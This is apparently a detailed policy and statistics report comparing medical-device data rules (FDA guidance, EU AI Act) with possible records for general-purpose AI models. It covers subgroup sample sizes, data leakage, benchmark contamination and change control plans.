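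The Commission can limit duties that overlap with device law, but this power should be hard to apply to Article 10(3), which has no counterpart in device law. The marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify the limits, a year earlier than the date in Orrick's summary.

The Omnibus widened the permission to use sensitive personal data to detect bias and moved it from Article 10(5) to a new *Article 4a*. Besides the safeguards already described, a maker must record why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

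Two of the conditions could hinder good testing. No other party may access the data, which appears to make it hard to have an outside laboratory do the analysis. The maker must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, so it may have no data left to repeat the check on the next version.

Makers of high-risk devices, unlike developers of general-purpose models, also have a duty to look for bias, under Article 10(2)(f) and (g).

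### How many patients a subgroup result needs

Suppose the firm tests its software on 1,000 adults, 30% of whom have pneumonia. Sixty of the adults, or 6%, are over 85, and 18 of these 60 have pneumonia. The software finds 16 of the 18, so its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it finds) is 89% in this age group.

One more missed patient would have lowered that figure to 83%. A confidence interval shows how much room chance has left. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, works well for small samples. For an observed proportion p among n patients, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

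(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.889 and n = 18, this gives (0.996 ± 0.180) / 1.213, or about 67% to 97%. The result is compatible with software that misses anywhere from one in thirty to one in three ill patients over 85.

The next table shows what the firm would need for a narrower interval, assuming that it recruits patients at random and that the software keeps finding eight out of nine.

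| Ill patients over 85 | Found | 95% interval | All patients over 85 | Total test patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 16 | 67% to 97% | 60 | 1,000 |
| 72 | 64 | 80% to 94% | 240 | 4,000 |
| 162 | 144 | 83% to 93% | 540 | 9,000 |
| 450 | 400 | 86% to 91% | 1,500 | 25,000 |

Narrowing the interval to about five points either way would take nine times as many patients. Deliberately recruiting older patients would cost much less. If the firm added 480 people over 85 to the original 1,000, it would get the same precision for that group with 1,480 patients in total. It would then have to weight the results to match the true age mix before reporting an overall figure.

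Software can fail a small group completely and still have a high overall sensitivity. The whole test set contains 300 ill patients, so software that missed all 18 who were over 85 and found everyone else would have a sensitivity of 94%. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the worst case. If S is the overall sensitivity and x is the subgroup's share of patients, the subgroup's sensitivity can be as low as 1 − (1 − S)/x. They applied it to a widely studied chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84%, in studies where women made up 47% of patients on average. Sensitivity for women could have been as low as 66%. This is a mathematical limit, not an estimate of the product's performance, but only subgroup results can rule it out.

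The FDA asks for a statistically adequate sample of a subgroup only when the maker claims a specific level of performance for that group. Otherwise the maker should include "reasonable numbers" of patients from the subgroup so that the results are meaningful, a lower standard that eighteen ill patients still hardly meet.

Small samples can also suggest differences that don't exist. A firm that compares 20 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one to appear different by chance, which is why the FDA wants firms to settle the statistical plan in advance.

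The films that the software rejects matter too. Suppose it rejected three more films of ill patients over 85 as too blurred. If the firm counts them as misses, sensitivity falls to 16/21, or 76%. The draft recommends a worst-case calculation of this kind because a film that the software classes as poor may just show a difficult case.

### How devices perform across groups and sites

Few published studies contain the numbers needed for such checks. Walston and colleagues collected 545 validation studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Only 77 studies reported both the number of patients and the device's performance for any sex, age, or racial or ethnic group, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report subgroup results. Of 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis software, 14 were probably too small even to compare men and women.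 Regulators may have seen more data than the makers published.

The strongest evidence of equal performance comes from breast screening in the UK, where two people normally read each mammogram. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* replaced the second reader with AI in a retrospective analysis of 306,839 cases from three regions. The AI workflows were at least as good as two human readers, within a set margin, on every measure and in every subgroup by age, breast density and ethnicity. But the AI's results on its own varied between subgroups. It flagged 41.2% of the cancers that had appeared between screening rounds, with a range of 33.3% to 46.8% across subgroups.

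Even a large study can be inconclusive about small subgroups. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covered 45,602 women and found no notable differences between subgroups, but 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. For women scanned on Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 points lower with AI than with human readers, but this estimate was based on only 35 cases, and its interval extended from 14.3 points lower to no difference.

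*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that in one group defined by neighbourhood deprivation, the AI's sensitivity was seven points higher than the first human reader's, yet it failed the test of being no more than five points worse. The group had 2,192 women but few cancers, so the interval ran from about 10 points worse to 24 points better. A regulator would be wrong to treat this failed test as proof of bias. Nor does a non-significant difference prove equality, especially in small studies such as *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*, which found no significant differences by age, race and ethnicity, or breast density among 202 patients.

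The mix of patients matters even when the model stays the same. Screening software scores each mammogram and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for screening and Britain those aged 50 to 70, so a threshold that suits one country may not suit the other. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* reports simulations of thresholds set on data with the wrong age mix. In the worst case, the false positive rate was 159.5% higher than expected. The cancer detection rate rose by at most 27%.

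A model's performance can also vary with equipment and location. One lung-nodule detector authorised in Japan found 65% of nodules on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient depending on the scanner's manufacturer, according to *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* describes "substantial but variable" performance losses when researchers tested ECG software at new institutions.

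Radiology software typically seems to lose a modest amount of accuracy at outside sites, but the worst losses are serious. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* cites a pooled review of 89 radiology AI studies, in which the median fall in AUC at outside sites was about 0.03. AUC measures accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Specificity, the share of healthy people the software correctly clears, fell by as much as 24 percentage points.

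Three sites may therefore be enough to show that performance varies, but too few to show how bad it can get. Makers also do not always test devices far beyond well-equipped hospitals. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* examined the 34 devices with registered trials and reported that most of the trials took place at single academic centres or in well-resourced health systems.

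### A model with no intended-use population

All these checks compare the data with a known population. Sixty patients over 85 may be too many or too few, depending on who will have their chests X-rayed. A general-purpose model has no such population. Its developer could set the share of Kazakh text by the number of Kazakh speakers, the number of expected customers or the importance of what they will ask, and would get a different answer each time.

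The AI Act defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, but its duties for general-purpose models do not depend on an intended purpose. The FDA faces a milder form of this problem with generative devices, which may have many uses within medicine. The agency issued a discussion paper on these devices in August (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency is considering a "competency-based" approach.

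Developers could respond by declaring the model's main uses, documenting what the data cover, or leaving the question to downstream developers. Research on languages and dialects is a good test of these options because it shows where current models work less well and whether a given record would have revealed those weaknesses.

### Declaring the main uses

A developer could list the uses it expects and advertises, such as writing code, tutoring and answering health questions, and treat each one as an intended use. It could then identify the users and test the model on them. If it borrowed the EU definition, it could not advertise a model for health advice and omit that use from its file. After release, the developer can compare its list with what people actually ask.

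However, an intended use is incomplete without a stated population. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) put 50 questions to eight models in English, Kazakh and Mongolian, covering facts, reasoning, technical subjects and local culture. The models did 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points worse in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. Fifty questions are too few to rank individual models, but a gap of this size across eight models is hard to dismiss. A developer that declared "answering factual questions" as the intended use and tested only in English would have missed it. Each declared use therefore needs a list of languages and user groups, much as the X-ray firm specifies adults.

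This approach works best for a handful of important uses. The developer cannot foresee every use, and the undeclared ones would remain undocumented.

### Documenting coverage by language, region and domain

A developer can describe how much of a model's training text is in each language, from each region and on each subject, without predicting who will use the model. Software can produce most of these estimates, and the developer can check them against a sample. The record would help users avoid relying on the model where its data have the clearest gaps. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested six families of models and found that accuracy on a direct test of linguistic ability was close to chance in the languages with the least data.

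It is hard to choose categories for a coverage table that are fine enough to be useful. German is one of the best-documented languages on the web, yet *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) found that models did poorly when asked to define words from the dialect of Mainz or to supply the word for a given definition. A single row for "German" would hide this. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with Indian languages, which people often type in Latin letters. Models do worse on this text than on the same language in its own script, even when they seem to identify what the writer wants.

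Models also have gaps within English. *DialectLLM* (2026) tested 17 models and found that even Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models, struggled to identify and generate varieties such as Nigerian and Philippine English. The test does not establish the paper's claim that a model that cannot recognise a variety cannot reliably understand its speakers, since many people understand accents they cannot name. The results still give a developer reason to check how well the model answers speakers of these varieties.

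The amount of training text in a language is also an imperfect guide to performance. According to the survey, the software that splits text into pieces for a model often breaks words from less common languages into many fragments, which makes the words harder to learn. Two models with the same share of Amharic in their training data could therefore differ considerably in how well they handle the language. A coverage table needs test results beside the data shares, just as the FDA asks for both the distribution of patients and the results by subgroup.

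Test questions are easier to obtain than ill patients, which gives the developer an advantage over the device maker. With about 160 questions in a language, the developer could measure an accuracy near 89% to within five points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 90% in English and 85% in another language, it would need about 680 questions in each language, or fewer if the two sets are translations of each other. Competent speakers are harder to find. *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* (2026) reports that traditional automatic measures failed badly at judging translations into Bengali dialects, so the researchers needed people to validate the translations.

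### Leaving the duty to the downstream developer

Because a firm that builds a Kazakh health service knows its users and the developer of the underlying model does not, it makes sense for the firm to show that the product works for those users. The FDA's discussion paper follows this principle for devices. It raises the possibility of a separate file on a foundation model, but device sponsors would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

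The language studies suggest that this firm could find a problem more easily than fix it. Beibitkhan tried having models reason in English and then translate the answer back. This raised scores by 2.2 to 4.3 points for models built to be bilingual but did not help English-dominant ones. For the Mainz dialect, worked examples and automatically extracted rules helped only modestly. Further training might help more, but the Mainz researchers also want developers to include new dialect material in training, and a downstream firm has little control over that.

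The firm might not notice the problem. Beibitkhan found that the models' answers in Kazakh and Mongolian stayed fluent while becoming less accurate, so a product team that checked only for fluency would miss the errors. If the developer passed on no information, every firm serving Kazakh speakers would have to discover the weakness for itself. People who use the developer's own chatbot would have no downstream firm to test it for them.

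Dividing the work makes more sense. Only the developer can describe the training data, and it can test the model in each language once for everyone who builds on it. The downstream firm can then test its product on its own users and report sample sizes and subgroup results, as device makers already know how to do.

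## Keeping test data apart from training data

Suppose the X-ray firm had trained its software on films of the same patients it later used for the test. Finding pneumonia in 16 of the 18 ill patients over 85 would then be weak evidence of how well the software handles new patients. Device makers guard against this by keeping test data out of reach of the people and processes that develop the model, which is called sequestration. Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into development anyway, and it usually makes a model look better than it is.

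### Splits, access and versions

In its draft, the FDA asks a maker how it divided its development data into sets for training, tuning and "tuning evaluation", and what development work it used each set for. The X-ray firm might train on 32,000 of its 40,000 films, use 4,000 to choose the score above which the software flags a film, and use the last 4,000 to check that choice. None of these films belongs in the final test, for which the firm would collect films from other hospitals.

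The maker also describes the controls that keep the test data away from development. This item is one line long and lets the maker choose them. The firm could give the test films to a statistician outside the development team, restrict access to named staff and log every time someone opens a file.

Finally, the maker states which version of the model it tested, how that version differs from the one it will release, and whether the differences could affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA wants to be sure nobody has adjusted the model to suit the test data without the agency's agreement. Suppose the maker tries 20 versions of its software on 300 ill patients and reports only the best result. If every version has a true sensitivity of 85% and their errors are independent, the best one will score about 89% on average, by luck alone. Real versions of one model share many mistakes, so the gain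 would be smaller. But a reader who saw only the 89% could not tell how much of it was due to luck.

### One patient on both sides of a split

Leakage can happen even if nobody on the development team opens a test file. The firm's 40,000 films come from 31,000 patients, some of whom may have had a second film to check whether their pneumonia had cleared. If 9,000 patients had two films each and the rest had one, and the firm had set aside a random fifth of the films for testing, about 36% of the test films would show a patient whose other film was in the training set. The software could do well on those films by recognising a pacemaker or an old rib fracture. To prevent this, the firm has to keep all of a patient's films in the same set.

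The problem is worse when each patient supplies many images. A widely used malaria dataset contains 27,558 images of blood cells from only about 200 patient slides, and researchers usually split it at random by cell, according to *MalariaNet*. Cells from almost every slide then end up in both the training and test sets. Splitting by slide would have been easy, because every file name includes the slide's identifier. Even a ready-made split can be faulty. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* found a 92% overlap between the training and test sets in one version of a popular collection of eye scans.

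Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, measured how leakage affects accuracy. An EEG records electrical activity in the brain, and researchers commonly cut each person's recording into short segments and treat every segment as a separate example. Racz and Csukly trained several kinds of model to tell people with schizophrenia from healthy people in three public datasets, splitting the data once by segment and once by person. Each pair of figures in the table gives the accuracy with the leaky split by segment, then the accuracy with the clean split by person.

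| Model | MSU (84 people) | RepOD (28 people) | SU-SZ (77 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network for images | 85%, 81% | 86%, 58% | 80%, 68% |
| Decision trees | 95%, 82% | 97%, 65% | 94%, 65% |
| REVE, pre-trained on a large body of EEG data | 96%, 83% | 98%, 73% | 89%, 59% |

The datasets are small, so the clean figures are uncertain, but every drop except the smallest (from 85% to 81%) was statistically significant. A more advanced model did not help. Leakage also occurred when researchers used the whole dataset to choose which measurements the model would see before splitting it. In a separate test, this mistake added about nine points on average.

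Racz and Csukly also checked 95 published articles. Of the 99 evaluations described clearly enough to judge, 74 had at least one of these two faults. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% with leakage and 86% without.

*Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* describes an experiment on brain scans in which accuracy also fell, from 94% to 66%, once the researchers split the data by person instead of by image slice. Often a reader cannot tell which method a study used. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental X-ray models, found that only four of 16 publications confirmed that they had split by patient. These are research papers, not applications to sell a device, but they show that reported accuracy can depend heavily on how the data were split, which a record can state in one line.

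### Confounders that survive a clean split

Splitting by patient does not solve the problem of the rulers in the FDA's melanoma example. A ruler is a confounder, meaning it tends to appear with the disease in the data but is not part of it. *CAMEO* (2026) explains that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) reports, from what it calls a very rough count, that 13% of the cancerous images in a public collection and 5% of the benign ones contained some kind of measure. The networks learned to exploit this difference.

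At those rates, a set of 1,000 cancerous and 1,000 benign images would include 180 with a ruler, of which 130, or 72%, would show cancer. A random split by patient gives the test set roughly the same proportions, so the shortcut still works there.

Confounders can also be correlated with a harmless diagnosis. In a set of 25,331 skin images, *ICON decomposition* (2026) found a correlation of 0.18 between rulers and melanoma, and 0.22 between a red colour artefact and benign moles. A model that relied on the red colour could miss cancers.

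Test data from another clinic will expose a confounder only if that clinic works differently, and dermatologists in many places measure suspicious moles with a ruler. The FDA warns that confounders present in both the development and the validation data are particularly hard to identify. The maker has to look for them directly, for example by reporting results separately for images with and without a ruler, or by covering the ruler and running the test again. Both checks require a record of which images contain a ruler.

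### Benchmarks in the training data

Developers of general-purpose models usually test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are on the public web, so a developer that trains on a web crawl may also train on its own test questions. This form of leakage is called contamination. The FDA scientists Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025) write in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* that contamination is hard to identify because models' training data are hard to trace. They cite an experiment in which subtle changes to HumanEval, a set of programming problems, lowered the scores of 51 models by 39.4% on average. The altered problems may have been harder, which would explain some of the drop.

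*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a more direct test using two copies of a small model. One was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six whole benchmarks. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, and the clean copy averaged 42.5%. On one set of mathematics problems, the contaminated copy scored 44.5%, while a model trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored 37.5%.

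Developers look for copied test questions by cutting each question into runs of consecutive words, called n-grams, and searching the training data for the same runs. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3. This method can miss paraphrases and translations. Suppose a test asks, "A nurse has 12 vials and uses 3 a day. How many days will they last?" A web page might ask when a clinic with twelve ampoules will run out if it needs three daily. The arithmetic is the same, but the two texts have no run of words in common. A German translation of the question would share hardly any words with it. Searching for shorter runs catches more lightly edited copies but also flags more text that was not copied.

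Another difficulty, besides rewording, is that fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data can remain after a developer has removed every exact copy of the test data, as *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out.

Developers can also search by meaning. Software converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Comparing embeddings can catch paraphrases and, if the software handles both languages, translations. *IronLLM* (2026), a paper on a family of small language models, used both methods and reported scores with and without the flagged questions. The differences were small on most benchmarks. But it searched the pre-training data only for five-word runs and used embeddings only on the later fine-tuning data, so a paraphrase in the pre-training data could have gone undetected.

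### How much the searches miss

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for reworded test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They converted about 260 GB of text into embeddings, covering 1% of the pre-training data and all the data from later training stages. For each test question, they took the closest passages and had another language model judge whether learning to solve the passage's task would be enough to solve the question.

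By this standard, every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one duplicate in the data. So did 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of harder contest problems. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

This definition of a duplicate is broad. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate in the training data is another function that flattens one. Few teachers would call it cheating if a student learned from that second function before attempting the exercise.

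Spiesberger and colleagues' training experiments partly answer this objection. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half it had not trained on, while training on merely similar text had almost no effect. Scores on a related benchmark did not rise, which suggests that the model had learned the style of the test more than the skill, but this comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scores close to chance there.

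The gain on MuSR was still 10 to 11 points when only 4 in every 10,000 training items were duplicates, the rate the researchers estimate for real data. They found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo data they searched, so the experiment shows how much such exposure can raise scores but doesn't measure its effect on Olmo's published scores.

A large developer can afford a thorough search. Producing the embeddings took about two days on eight H100 chips. Embedding a hundred times as much data would take about two days on 800 chips, and judging the matches would be an additional expense.

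### Private and newly written tests

If searches miss this much, a developer can test with questions that were never public. Questions written after the developer stopped collecting training data cannot appear in it word for word. Once the questions are published, later models may train on them, so test writers have to keep producing new ones. A private test lasts longer, but to test a closed model, its holder usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers and needs an assurance that the developer will not keep them.

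The MuSR result is a problem for benchmarks that publish some questions and keep the rest private, because training on the public questions could raise scores on the private ones just as much. The remedy for an X-ray model is to test it at another hospital, and the closest equivalent for a language model is a test written by different authors who have not followed the same template.

The FDA considers similar problems in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices. According to the consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency names contamination, saturation and lack of representativeness as weaknesses of public benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when most models score so high that it no longer separates them. Garcia and colleagues illustrate poor representativeness with models that did well on multiple-choice questions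 from the US medical licensing exam but struggled with more complex clinical scenarios. The law firm WSGR reports that the FDA also asks whether qualified third parties could keep sequestered datasets. These are topics for discussion and do not represent FDA policy.

### What a developer would have to record

Keeping a sequestered test set, with a record of access and versions, is the device practice that transfers most directly to general-purpose models. It requires neither an intended use nor a complete account of the training data, and it works the same way whether a model was trained on 40,000 X-ray films or billions of pages. The search for overlap between training and test data is harder to transfer, because the X-ray firm can compare patient numbers but the developer of a general-purpose model has to compare meanings.

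| Record | X-ray firm | Developer of a general-purpose model | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the test | Hospitals that supplied no training films | Authors, date and version of each benchmark, and whether it was public | Compare the date with the end of data collection |
| Access | Who opened the test films, and when | Who held the questions, and whether the developer's servers stored them | Compare with the test holder's own log |
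| Model tested | Version, and differences from the one on sale | The same, plus the instructions and tools the model had | Run the test again on the released model |
| Attempts | Number of versions tested | The same | Compare with the test holder's count |
| Overlap search | Patient numbers compared across sets | Method, cut-off, and share of each training stage searched | Add known duplicates and count how many the search finds |
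| Effect on scores | Results without any overlapping patients | Scores with and without flagged questions | Recalculate from the answers to each question |

Outside checks can find errors that the developer has missed. The Olmo team had filtered its data and reported Olmo 3's results on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues nevertheless found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic in one of the model's training datasets. They could find the copies only because the data were public. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

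When the training data are secret, an auditor could add 100 reworded and translated test questions to a copy of the data before the developer searches it for contamination. If the search found only six of them, a report of "no contamination detected" would be very weak evidence that the original data contained no test questions.

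## Controlling changes to data and model after release

All the records described so far cover only one version of a model. A year after release, the X-ray firm may want to retrain its software because hospitals have bought a new make of X-ray machine whose films look slightly different. The retrained version will have been trained on different data, so the original test results can't show how well it works. In the United States, retraining often needs a new application because it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

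Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the maker does not need to file that application for changes the FDA authorised in advance. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA first issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), appeared on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

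The FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) stressed that plans are optional. The guidance does not bind makers, but an authorised plan does. If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA will generally regard the device as "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court injunction.

### The parts of a plan

A plan contains a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. Suppose the X-ray firm sells its software as a triage tool, which moves films with possible pneumonia to the top of a radiologist's list. The FDA has authorised it for two makes of X-ray machine, and the firm expects to add more. Its plan might look like this:

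| Part of the plan | What the FDA wants to know | The firm's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | What will change, how often, by hand or automatically, and whether every site gets the same update | Retraining for other digital X-ray machines that meet a stated image specification; at most twice a year; by staff; one version for all hospitals |
| Protocol: data management | How the maker will collect, label and separate new data | 3,000 films from at least three hospitals for each new make; two radiologists label them independently; an outside statistician holds the test films |
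| Protocol: retraining | What triggers retraining and which parts of the model may change | Starts when all the films are in; the model's structure stays the same |
| Protocol: evaluation | Measures, statistical tests and limits | Sensitivity may fall by at most 3 points overall and 5 in any subgroup; specificity by at most 3 overall |
| Protocol: update procedure | How users will hear of the change and how the maker will monitor it | New labelling and release notes; monthly review of missed cases; criteria for restoring the old version |
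| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | Hospitals can use new machines; results may worsen on the old ones, so the firm tests both |

The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve performance and accepting images from other equipment. A maker can also plan to improve results for a particular group of patients. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes adding a subpopulation as a slight change of intended use. Under the FDA's narrower wording, the group must already belong to the population for which the agency authorised the device, and every change must stay within the intended use.

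The FDA wants the maker to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one, because small losses can add up. If the firm compared each version only with the one before, four updates could each lose 2.5 points of sensitivity and stay within the limit, for a total loss of 10 points. Similarly, a competitor that cites the X-ray tool in its own 510(k) application has to compare its product with the tool as it was before any changes under the plan, unless the FDA has since cleared a changed version in a later application.

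Reviewers may ask for revisions before they accept a plan. If problems remain, the FDA can still authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan, as Al-Faruque (2024) reported in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*.

### A retrained model that fails for one subgroup

The firm retrains its software for the new machine and tests it on films from 2,000 patients with pneumonia, all taken on the two older makes. The authorised version reads the same films. This makes the comparison more precise, because only the patients on whom the two versions disagree affect the result. If the old version alone finds b patients and the new version alone finds c, out of n patients, the change in sensitivity and its approximate 95% interval are:

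(c − b)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Among the 200 patients over 85, the old version finds 20 that the new version misses, and the new version finds 4 that the old one misses. The change is −16/200, or −8.0 ± 4.7 percentage points. Under the firm's statistical plan, an update passes only if the whole interval lies above the limit.

| Patients with pneumonia | Old version finds | New version finds | Change in points (95% interval) | Limit | Result |
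|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 aged 18 to 64 | 900 (90.0%) | 905 (90.5%) | +0.5 (−0.8 to +1.8) | −5 | Pass |
| 800 aged 65 to 85 | 704 (88.0%) | 695 (86.9%) | −1.1 (−2.8 to +0.6) | −5 | Pass |
| 200 over 85 | 176 (88.0%) | 160 (80.0%) | −8.0 (−12.7 to −3.3) | −5 | Fail |
| All 2,000 | 1,780 (89.0%) | 1,760 (88.0%) | −1.0 (−2.1 to +0.1) | −3 | Pass |

The overall result again hides poor results among patients over 85. The interval for that group includes falls smaller than 5 points, so the true fall might be acceptable. The update still fails, because the firm has to show that the fall is within the limit. The same version would have passed under a rule that blocked an update only when the data proved a fall of more than 5 points. A plan that says only "at most 5 points" doesn't specify which rule applies.

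The rule also requires the test to include enough patients. The two versions disagree on 12% of patients over 85, so the firm would need about 185 ill patients in that group, rather than the 18 in its original test, to pass even if both versions found the same number.

The FDA wants the protocol to state that, after a failed test, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. The maker may test again only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a batch of damaged test files. The agency added this exception in the final guidance, as the law firm King & Spalding noted in *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). Suppose the X-ray firm traces its failure to new training films that came mostly from outpatient clinics, which see few people over 85. The plan covers data collection, so the exception does not apply.

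The old version stays on the market while the firm collects more films of older patients and retrains. The firm should then test on fresh films, or at least restrict how often it reuses the old ones, so that the new version does not pass by luck. Under the authorised plan, it cannot relax the limit or tell hospitals not to use the failed version for patients over 85. It also cannot run the new version only on the new machines, because it promised in the plan to use one version for all hospitals. The firm would very probably need the FDA's permission before taking any of these steps.

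### What still needs a new application

A maker generally needs a new application for a significant change that the plan does not list, or for a listed change that it cannot carry out as planned. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, which resembles the X-ray tool, software looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays. Its plan covers improving sensitivity and supporting additional machines. The maker uses the same images to train the software to also find collapsed lungs. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the maker still needs a new application because the plan did not mention it.

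In another example, a maker retrains a monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The new version can predict instability before it begins, which nobody had planned. The maker needs a new application before it can advertise this ability, partly because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. A third maker carries out a listed change to software that recommends ventilator settings, but it also needs a new application because it has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

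Changes to the plan usually require an application as well. Changes too small to need an application don't belong in a plan, and the maker records them in its quality management system. If the device relies on another firm's model, that firm may change the model without involving the device maker, and the device maker's plan can't prevent this.

The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself automatically. King & Spalding doubts that this will work for devices that learn continuously, because the maker still has to verify and validate the entire device for each change. Devices on the market are generally locked, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing updates to medical AI. A locked model can gradually lose accuracy as patients and equipment change, and *AEGIS* points out that such a decline does not count as an event that makers must report to the FDA.

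### How many devices have plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois et al., 2026) found predetermined change control plans for 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez et al., 2025) found plans for 28 of the 168 devices (16.7%) it counted for 2024 alone.

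These counts are hard to reconcile. A review of radiology devices, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, found 22 with plans from 2025. Together with Almarie and colleagues' 28 for 2024, that makes 50, which is more than Dabek and colleagues' total for three years. Inconsistencies in the FDA's own records may explain part of the difference. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans, the review found discrepancies between the agency's database and the device's public summary. On any of these counts, though, most makers have gone without a plan.

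The radiology plans mostly cover retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment and improvements to the algorithm. These are modest changes to how a device performs an existing task. The review also mentions that the FDA recently refused to exempt computer-aided detection devices from 510(k) review, so their makers can keep proposing plans as part of that process.

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, is a published example of a plan in use. The software reads CT scans to help doctors distinguish idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, from similar diseases. The FDA authorised the software and its plan together in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can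 breathe out after a full breath. If the breathing test result is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

Under the plan, version 2 had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and the company had to show that neither had fallen by 10 points or more. The researchers, some of whom work for IMVARIA, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. Version 1 found 34 of them (41.0%) and version 2 found 37 (44.6%). The 95% interval for the difference ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so version 2 passed. Finding three more patients is not good evidence that version 2 is better, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues do not claim a statistically clear improvement.

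A 10-point limit is generous for a device that finds 41% of patients. A true fall of 9 points would be within the limit, yet the device would miss more than a fifth of the patients it used to find. The company had also based its original authorisation on these 300 patients. None of them was in the training data, but the company knew version 1's results on them when it built version 2. The FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will prevent such knowledge from influencing development.

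### Planned changes in EU law

From August 2028, Article 43(4) of the AI Act will require a new conformity assessment, normally by a notified body, when the maker of a high-risk device makes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the maker did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Changes that the maker fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation are exempt. Legislators wrote the exemption for systems that continue to learn after sale, but a planned one-off retraining should not need a new assessment either, because the definition covers only unplanned changes.

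*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the maker's description must be. The X-ray firm's entry covers any digital machine that meets an image specification. The FDA accepts similar wording in its example of skin software for smartphone cameras. A notified body might also accept the firm's entry, or insist on a list of named machines.

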